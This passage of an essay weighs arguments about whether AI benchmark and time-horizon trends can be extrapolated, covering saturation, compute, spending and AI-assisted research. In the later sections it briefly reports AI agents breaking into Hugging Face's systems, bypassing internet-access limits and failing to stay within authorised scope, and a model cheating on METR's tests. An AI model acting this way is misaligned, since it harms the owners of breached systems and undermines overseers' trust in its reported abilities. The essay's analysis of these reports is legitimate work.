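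In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months, until March 2028. At 75%, it would happen around November 2027. Both calculations assume a constant pace, although the scenario depends on the pace increasing. The authors also graded themselves and had to decide how to combine very different measures. Still, their published figures were specific enough for others to check, and the result they reported was unfavourable to them.

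This error is small compared with the one on MATH, where progress was more than four times as fast as forecasters expected. But the MATH result was the most extreme of four, while the figure for *AI 2027* is an average over many measures. The scenario's boldest claims are also about 2027 and later, when its authors expected AI to accelerate its own development. If that doesn't happen, a forecast that was only slightly too fast at first could still turn out badly wrong.

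Extending METR's trend from early 2025 at its long-run pace would instead have underestimated progress. It would have predicted a time horizon of about three hours and twenty minutes a year later, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours.

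## What a rising benchmark line measures

Someone can forecast benchmark scores accurately without learning much about AI. People who ask doubters what will stop the scores from rising make two assumptions, either of which can be wrong: that the scores measure an ability worth worrying about, and that a slowdown in the scores would mean the ability was improving more slowly.

### Why a percentage has to level off

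FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a benchmark score can approach 100%. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had since corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. But the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, the best system in July 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

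The score rose by more than 90 points in 14 months. It can now rise by at most 2.4 more, and Epoch has declared the tier saturated. The chart will look flat from now on whether progress in mathematical ability speeds up, slows down or stops, so the flat part is not evidence for either side.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially* draws a different conclusion from charts of this kind. It is a reply to Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton, who had drawn exponential curves through scores on four tests with a maximum of 100%. The writer is right that those curves make no sense. On GDPval, which measures how often AI's work beats that of human experts, Mollick's curve doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% in April 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, his curve was too high for each of the latest eight models.

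The 100% ceiling on GPQA Diamond may be a fact about the test alone, so scores levelling off near it doesn't necessarily mean that AI is improving more slowly. The writer treats it as evidence that AI is slowing, arguing that if a score is meaningful, its ceiling must be too. But a height chart can measure a child accurately up to 150 cm, and a child who outgrows it hasn't stopped growing.

Scores can also be misleading before they reach the ceiling. The writer notes that GPT-5.4 gained only 12 points on GDPval over GPT-5.2, less than any earlier step on Mollick's chart. GPT-5.4 scored 83%, so GPT-5.2 must have scored 71%, and the failure rate fell from 29% to 17%. The odds of success roughly doubled, from about 2.4 successes per failure to 4.9. The same doubling would take a system from 50% to 67%, a gain of 17 points. Whether GPT-5.4 was a small step therefore depends on whether one measures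 the gain in points or odds, and the test scores don't determine which is better.

### The same progress on three scales

METR's time horizon and Epoch's index both have no maximum, but their trends have different shapes. Apart from a change of pace in 2024, the index has risen in roughly a straight line while the time horizon has kept doubling. This difference doesn't mean that the two measures conflict.

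Suppose that an index of capability rises by 15 points a year. Suppose also that every five points double the length of task AI can do, and double its odds of solving a problem on some test. If the time horizon is one hour when the index is 115, then

time horizon in hours = 2^((index − 115)/5)

Fifteen points make three doublings, so the time horizon grows eightfold each year.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Test score |
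|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.5 minutes | 2% |
| 1 | 115 | 1 hour | 11% |
| 2 | 130 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 145 | 64 hours | 89% |
| 4 | 160 | 512 hours | 98% |

Each row describes a single system, but the index rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially, and the test score follows a sigmoid with its inflection point in year 2.

"Exponential" therefore describes how a particular measure grows. To say that capability itself grows exponentially, someone would need a scale on which twice the number means twice the capability, and nobody has one. Epoch's index isn't such a scale, since Epoch changed its units and zero point, which moved GPT-5's value from 2.7 to 150.

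The time horizon looks more promising because hours have a real zero, so 12 hours is twice six. But hours are an odd unit of capability. METR's estimate rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later. Measured in hours, that gain of about 7 was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

One explanation is that the time people need multiplies as tasks get harder. A mathematics student might answer an easy question in seconds and need weeks for a hard one. Working times differed by multiples even among the skilled people METR timed, and METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts came within a factor of three of a task's true length. If each step up in difficulty multiplies human working time, AI's time horizon will keep doubling as AI improves by equal steps.

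Changing the scale doesn't make AI any safer. If AI becomes dangerous once it can do 512-hour tasks, the systems in the table reach that point in year 4, when the index is 160. A doubter who calls this progress "merely linear" still predicts the same date.

The scale does matter when someone claims that a trend will continue in the same way. Between years 1 and 3, the test score rises by 39 points a year, and another 39 would take it to an impossible 128%. Extending the straight line on the index gives a sensible forecast. The scale also matters for Lindy's law, because Alexander measures a trend's age from when it last changed shape, and a trend can bend on one scale while staying straight on another.

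### When longer tasks are no harder

METR's method assumes that tasks become harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time humans take to complete them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

The two Berkeley statisticians used a model of the kind that examiners apply to pupils and exam questions:

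chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* × *d*))

where *a* is the system's ability, *d* is the task's difficulty and *b* is a constant shared by all the systems. They estimated difficulty from the systems' successes and failures. On average, it could follow any smooth curve that never falls as human working time rises, and METR's straight line is one possibility. Individual tasks and families of similar tasks could be easier or harder than the curve suggests.

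The analysis also accounted for METR running each system several times on the same task. If the runs were independent, they would have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of cases. This happened in 83%, so the repeated runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs would.

The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

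To check that their curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their predictions beat those from a variant of METR's method on all 12 scores they calculated. METR had already found that variant more accurate than its standard method. Much of the improvement came from six systems with METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the methods nearly agreed for the most capable systems.

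Doubters can't use this result to dismiss the trend. Nguyen and Fithian did not use release dates in their model, and they write that they "do not challenge" the exponential growth in METR's data. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it to human time. After they rescaled these estimates to match METR's chart, the two sets of values were almost identical. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to how the systems compare, even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

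The finding matters more for forecasts, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising evenly for tasks longer than the ones METR used. If difficulty levels off again over some range of task lengths, a small improvement in AI would make the time horizon shoot up. If difficulty rises steeply, the time horizon could almost stall while AI kept improving. Either a doubter or an extrapolator could therefore be right about whether the trend bends and still be wrong about AI progress.

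### Too few long tasks

METR had little chance of detecting either kind of stretch with the tasks it used until November 2026. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those; the other 26 times were estimates. The Decoder reports that only five tasks would take 16 hours or more. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) already called the set "nearly saturated".

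METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating (exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods). METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
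| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are between four and five doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months. METR considered none of the three robust. It used partly other benchmark scores and partly the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other systems. This is a reasonable way to judge one system from poor data, but an extrapolator can't then cite that judgment as fresh evidence for the trend, because METR relied on the trend to reach it.

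### Whether companies game the tests

The Hacker News commenter who objected to Alexander's essay worried about companies aiming for high scores instead of real ability. This has damaged at least one well-known benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, and found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

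That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A system that wrote correct code for every problem might therefore score only 84%, while one that had memorised the expected answers could score higher. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

METR makes memorisation harder by keeping about 85% of its tasks private. When METR left out the public tasks, most systems' time horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main exception, almost entirely because it did very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

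But keeping tasks private doesn't prevent a company from training on similar ones. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time-horizon study, discussed this problem in a January note for METR (2026). Companies can turn any task that a computer can mark into a training exercise. To avoid overestimating how well AI does real work, METR would need tasks more realistic than the companies' own exercises, which Kwa says is hard.

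Gaming is still a poor explanation for the whole trend. METR's time horizon rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of roughly 200. If gaming had made the second figure four times too high, the time horizon would still have grown fiftyfold. If it inflated every system's result by the same factor, the growth rate wouldn't change. To produce the trend without any real improvement, the factor by which gaming inflates results would have to double every few months. But gaming could hide a recent slowdown, because it would only need to inflate the last few results.

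Extrapolators can also point out that different measures agree. Epoch's index combines dozens of benchmarks and has risen along with METR's time horizon. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although at different levels. A company's cheating on one test wouldn't explain all of these trends.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the tests have a lot in common. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly makes tasks that AI can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Developers also prefer tasks that a computer can mark, which are the easiest for companies to train on. Agreement between such tests is good evidence that no single test has misled everyone, but it doesn't show that AI is improving as fast at work that is hard to mark.

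Scores can also rise because companies spend more on each attempt. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* reports that on a benchmark of logic puzzles, the leading system, GPT-5.4, cost $8.08 per attempt, while the lower-scoring Gemini 3 Pro cost $1.27. Spending explains only part of the difference, since GPT-5.1 cost $0.28 and did better than the older o1, which cost $0.83 and was among the weakest systems. Even if a dangerous ability is expensive, a government or a large company may be able to afford it.

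### From test results to a dangerous level

Someone who uses a rising chart to warn of danger is claiming more than that the line will keep rising. Alexander asks doubters to explain why it would stop. Even if they can't, the person giving the warning still has to defend the other steps in the argument.

Anyone who extends the line to three years has to explain what they think an AI with that time horizon could do. Kwa calls speculation about time horizons of months or years "fraught". METR's tasks at the time were self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year time horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job with no help. Kwa writes that there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks in which an AI worked back and forth with a person.

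Extrapolators also have to say how reliable the AI would need to be. A 50% success rate could be enough for a hacker who can keep trying, but Kwa notes that some work isn't worth automating below 98%. The LessWrong reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long, because METR's model doesn't account for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. If horizons double every four months, correcting a tenfold overestimate would delay a forecast by about 13 months.

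People who extrapolate the trend to forecast dangerous AI also have to show that success on the tests carries over to the work that would make it dangerous. This is easiest for hacking, because METR's tasks include cybersecurity and a computer can usually check whether a break-in worked. It is harder for AI research, where people have to decide which questions are worth studying.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's first results from longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Another METR report that month found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR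 warned that the index behind this estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

An extrapolator could reply that AI is following the same path in these areas but started further back. Kwa reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If both double every four months, AI would still reach the dangerous level, about two years later.

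This reply works only if the gap between test results and real work isn't growing, and Naam argues that it is. He reports that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart predict. His data cover only four months at one company, and the staff may have started giving AI harder work as it improved. But if the gap keeps growing, METR's line could pass a supposedly dangerous level years before AI can do the research that would make it dangerous.

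## Whether the causes of AI progress are known well enough to forecast

People on both sides would rather have a model of AI progress than a rule for guessing without one. It would have to cover how fast AI companies can increase the resources they use and how much AI improves as a result. Forecasters know a good deal about the resources but much less about how much they improve AI.

### Computing power

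Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations.

Companies have increased the scale of training partly by training for longer. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year and account for roughly a third of the increase in scale since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But chips and methods keep improving, so a company planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to start later. On current trends, training runs for leading systems will reach that limit around 2027, though it could be as early as 2025 or as late as 2029.

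In a 2025 podcast, Epoch's Sevilla and Edelman said they expected growth to slow to between 2.5-fold and threefold a year, mainly for this reason. They still expected a training run of 10^29 calculations by 2030. That is 200 times the size of Grok 4's, and growth of just under threefold a year would reach it in five years.

Once runs stop getting longer, companies need more chips. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading companies can outgrow the total for a while by taking a larger share. If a company's computing power grew fourfold a year while the world's supply grew 2.5-fold, its share would rise by 60% a year, from 10% to 100% in less than five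 years. Epoch AI thinks the top companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth will then depend more directly on total chip production.

Construction times could also slow growth. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent chips almost at once and buy them within about six months, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds about a year of waiting. In 2025 OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer waits would delay this to around 2035.

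This forecast gives a cause and a date for the slowdown, as extrapolators ask doubters to do. Early evidence is against it, since OpenAI's spending is now growing threefold a year, when growth was predicted to slow from 2.2-fold. But delays get longer as projects get bigger, so most of the predicted slowdown would still be ahead.

### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which own much of the world's AI computing power, planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put their latest plans at $720 billion to $740 billion. The table shows what their spending would be if it kept growing 77% a year and compares it with world output, assumed to be about $115 trillion now and to grow 5% a year, including inflation.

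| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.8% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 5% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 14% |
| 2034 | $70 trillion | 41% |
| 2036 | $219 trillion | 117% |

The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, including what it spends on houses, roads and factories. Four companies can't spend more than that, so their spending can't keep growing at 77% a year past about 2033. That growth will almost certainly end sooner, but the calculation doesn't show when. The 2030 figure is not clearly impossible. Britain put roughly 7% of its national income into railways at the peak of the 1840s boom, although that was only one country and it did so very briefly.

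The companies' cash may set an earlier limit. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that the four spent $496.7 billion on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $498 billion from their operations. Unless their income grows as fast as their spending, they will have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Investors are becoming less patient. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in October after reporting slower growth in advertising, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*.

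LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America estimates spending by the big data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. That is about 60% more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026, though the growth would be smaller if the bank counted more companies. A doubter can cite this as a slowdown, but an extrapolator can reply that such growth is still extremely fast.

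AI could keep improving even if spending stopped growing. If spending levelled off in 2030, companies would still buy $7 trillion worth of equipment every year, and the computing power that each dollar buys has been growing by about 40% a year.

### Electricity and text

The need for electricity mainly delays AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build, and residents may object to the data centre it would supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Nobody can derive a firm date from these obstacles, because companies can build elsewhere or generate their own power.

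Epoch AI has estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good-quality text and that developers will use them up between 2026 and 2032, according to the Longterm Wiki. Companies already work around this limit by generating text and by training AI on tasks that a computer can mark. But Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public figures on what companies spend on data, so outsiders can't tell how long these substitutes will last.

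### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. If efficiency triples, they need a third as much. Researchers usually can't observe efficiency directly, so they measure how much AI has improved and subtract what extra computing power explains. Any error in the estimated computing power therefore becomes an error in the efficiency estimate, and reliable computing power figures for models released since 2024 are scarce.

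Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast algorithms become more efficient, ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Over three years, the lowest would make algorithms about 3.4 times as efficient and the highest 1,000 times. Some of the difference arises because the lower figures cover only the first stage of training, while the tenfold figure covers the whole process. The low estimates come from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If new methods help mainly at large scale, companies that stop building bigger models will also gain less from better algorithms.

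### Why steady progress needs multiplying resources

Epoch's capabilities index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If better algorithms are worth as much as the computing power they save, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then

points gained per year = 6.5 × ln(growth in compute × growth in efficiency)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency give 17.6 points a year. This is close to the actual pace, since the index rose 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

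Because the index rises with the logarithm of resources, each equal gain requires multiplying resources by the same factor. Going from 10 units to 100 adds 15 points, the same as going from 1 to 10, but takes ten times as many extra units. Progress can therefore look steady only while companies keep multiplying their resources. The table shows what would happen if compute grew more slowly. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows in proportion, because researchers need compute for their experiments.

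| Yearly growth in compute | Points a year if efficiency still triples | Points a year if algorithmic progress slows too |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 13.1 | 10.0 |
| 1.4-fold | 9.3 | 3.7 |

The bottom row shows roughly what would happen if spending stopped growing and only the chips improved. Progress would continue at about half its former pace, or at a fifth of it in the worse case.

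*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies similar reasoning to METR's measure. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, and concludes that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. A seven-month doubling time would become 14 months. To test part of the model, the researchers compared larger and smaller versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were built with the same methods and differed only in compute. The time horizon grew at a fairly constant rate with compute over a ten-thousandfold range, though it levelled off a little at the top.

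They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if compute kept growing at its old rate. The dates already look too late, because METR's time horizon has doubled faster than every seven months, the rate they used. If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach a month's work in the summer of 2027, before the slowdown begins, and the slowdown would delay only tasks longer than that.

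### The change of pace in 2024

Since 2024, METR's time horizon has grown at roughly twice its long-run rate, and Epoch's index has also risen faster. The size of the change depends partly on the tasks used, since the time horizon's doubling time over this period is 89 days with METR's newer task set and 109 days with the older one.

If the time horizon's growth rate simply followed that of compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, doubling that rate would have required compute to grow about 25-fold a year instead of fivefold. Compute grew far more slowly than that. The time horizon probably grew faster because companies found a new use for compute in training reasoning models. A forecaster who had known in early 2024 exactly how many chips companies would buy could still have missed the acceleration.

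This supports Lizka's warning that people overlook ways round an obstacle, but it also gives doubters a reason to expect slower progress once this training is no longer a small part of the total. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord (2026) estimated in February that companies could expand this training about tenfold before it used as much compute as the earlier stage of training, and could afford roughly another tenfold after that. He expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He also thought METR's line might keep rising because companies were spending more on each attempt. The steady results so far are therefore weak evidence against his forecast.

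### AI that helps to improve AI

Progress could keep its pace without more chips or people if AI did enough of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI's own improvements would be enough to make progress accelerate. In their model, this happens if

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are both estimated to triple every year, so the return is 1. One more point on Epoch's index would then have to raise research effort by about 15%.

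Their evidence suggests the true figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point, compounded. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people rating their own productivity, but even if it were correct, it would fall short of the roughly tenfold gain needed to reach the threshold.

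Below the threshold, the loop still adds to progress. If the figures are 9% and 15%, each point gained by other means eventually leads to another 0.6 points, which lead to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points.

The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, but the other estimates they list give very different thresholds in the same formula with all other inputs unchanged.

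| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With tenfold growth, 9% would be enough and the loop would already be self-sustaining. That reading is probably too simple, because research effort may also have grown faster in recent years, which would raise the threshold again. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, a rate that would come to about $150,000 over a working year. OpenAI evidently values the help, but the spending doesn't show how much extra research the company gets from it.

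An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, and AI then has to improve the other step to reduce it much further. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and also think AI progress could accelerate on tasks a computer can check but not on other work.

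Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote in a July 2026 note for METR that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration in AI progress. The least certain part of their model was how much a more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI agents.

### Forecasts that name their causes

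The AI Futures Model, which Alexander tells doubters to consult, simulates AI taking over coding and then more of the judgment in AI research, with limits on computing power and staff. But its developers estimate when AI will be able to do all the coding partly by extending METR's time-horizon trend, so someone who distrusts that extrapolation has to distrust part of the model too.

A model that specifies the causes of AI progress can still produce a dubious result. *GATE* (2025) is a model in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates work, and the resulting growth pays for more investment. Epoch AI says the model implies that it would be best to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result it calls dubious. In practice, investors are unsure of the returns and prefer to build in stages, and data centres take years to finish.

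Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that trend lines work better for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but that forecasters should reason from causes about tasks it can't yet do. In his example, developers already have about as much computing power as a human brain needs, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one could take a total of anywhere from perhaps 10^30 calculations, the amount people have already used, to 10^45, the most that evolution might have needed. He treats each tenfold step in that range as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If total use grows a thousandfold by 2030, that covers three of the fifteen steps, or a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% in case his model is wrong, then says the true chance should be considerably higher because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

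Erdil's calculation starts from causes but needs a default assumption about probability for the part nobody understands. It spreads the probability evenly over tenfold steps, which is the same kind of assumption that Gott's formula requires about lifespans. A critic could accept all of Erdil's facts about the brain and get a very different answer by spreading the probability another way.

These forecasters mostly agree about chips and money but disagree about whether companies will find another productive use for computing power and how much AI will speed up research. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts prepared for governments, treats slower progress, continued progress and rapid acceleration as plausible up to 2030.

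### When developers decide to stop

In 2026 some developers deliberately slowed down. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it paused more training when an agent bypassed limits on its internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

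A forecaster could not have predicted these decisions from METR's earlier scores. So far, the decisions have also had little visible effect on later scores. By mid-November, Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored above the trend on Epoch's index. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week pause puts it only about 8% below the trend, while a one-year pause would leave it at an eighth of the trend value.

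Pauses could become more common as AI becomes more capable, because the incidents that prompt them will be more serious. They would then damp progress, as happens in an epidemic, but how much would depend on a few companies and governments. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, but President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. A company that stops alone also risks falling behind its rivals, so anyone forecasting a long pause has to explain why the others would join in.

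A doubter who expects companies and governments to pause AI development has named a possible cause for the trend to end. But the doubter can't use that pause to dismiss warnings about AI, because companies and governments are likely to pause only if they take those warnings seriously.

### What a default still has to cover

Extrapolators can explain fairly well what will drive AI progress over the next year or two. Companies have announced their spending, and Ord estimated that they still had room to expand the newer kind of training. For the 2030s, extrapolators have to explain what will replace the growth in spending. Their best candidate is using AI to do AI research, but by the available estimates its effect is not yet strong enough to do so.

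Doubters have given dates for several limits on growth in computing power, including the length of training runs around 2027, the leading companies' share of the world's chips a few years later, and money by 2033 at the latest. Together they make slower growth by the end of the decade more likely than not, but they don't imply a ceiling on AI progress. Even at 3.7 points a year, the slowest pace in the table, AI would gain 15 points in about four years. Anyone who says AI will never reach a given level still has to explain why more computing power would stop improving results before AI gets there.

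That last question still needs a default, but the default can apply to the link between computing power and ability instead of to the whole trend. In Whitfill and colleagues' test, the link held over four tenfold increases in computing power. If Lindy's law applies to these increases instead of to years, the link has a 4/7 chance (57%) of holding for three more. Companies would take just over four years to make those three increases if computing power kept growing fivefold a year, and about seven and a half years if it grew 2.5-fold a year.
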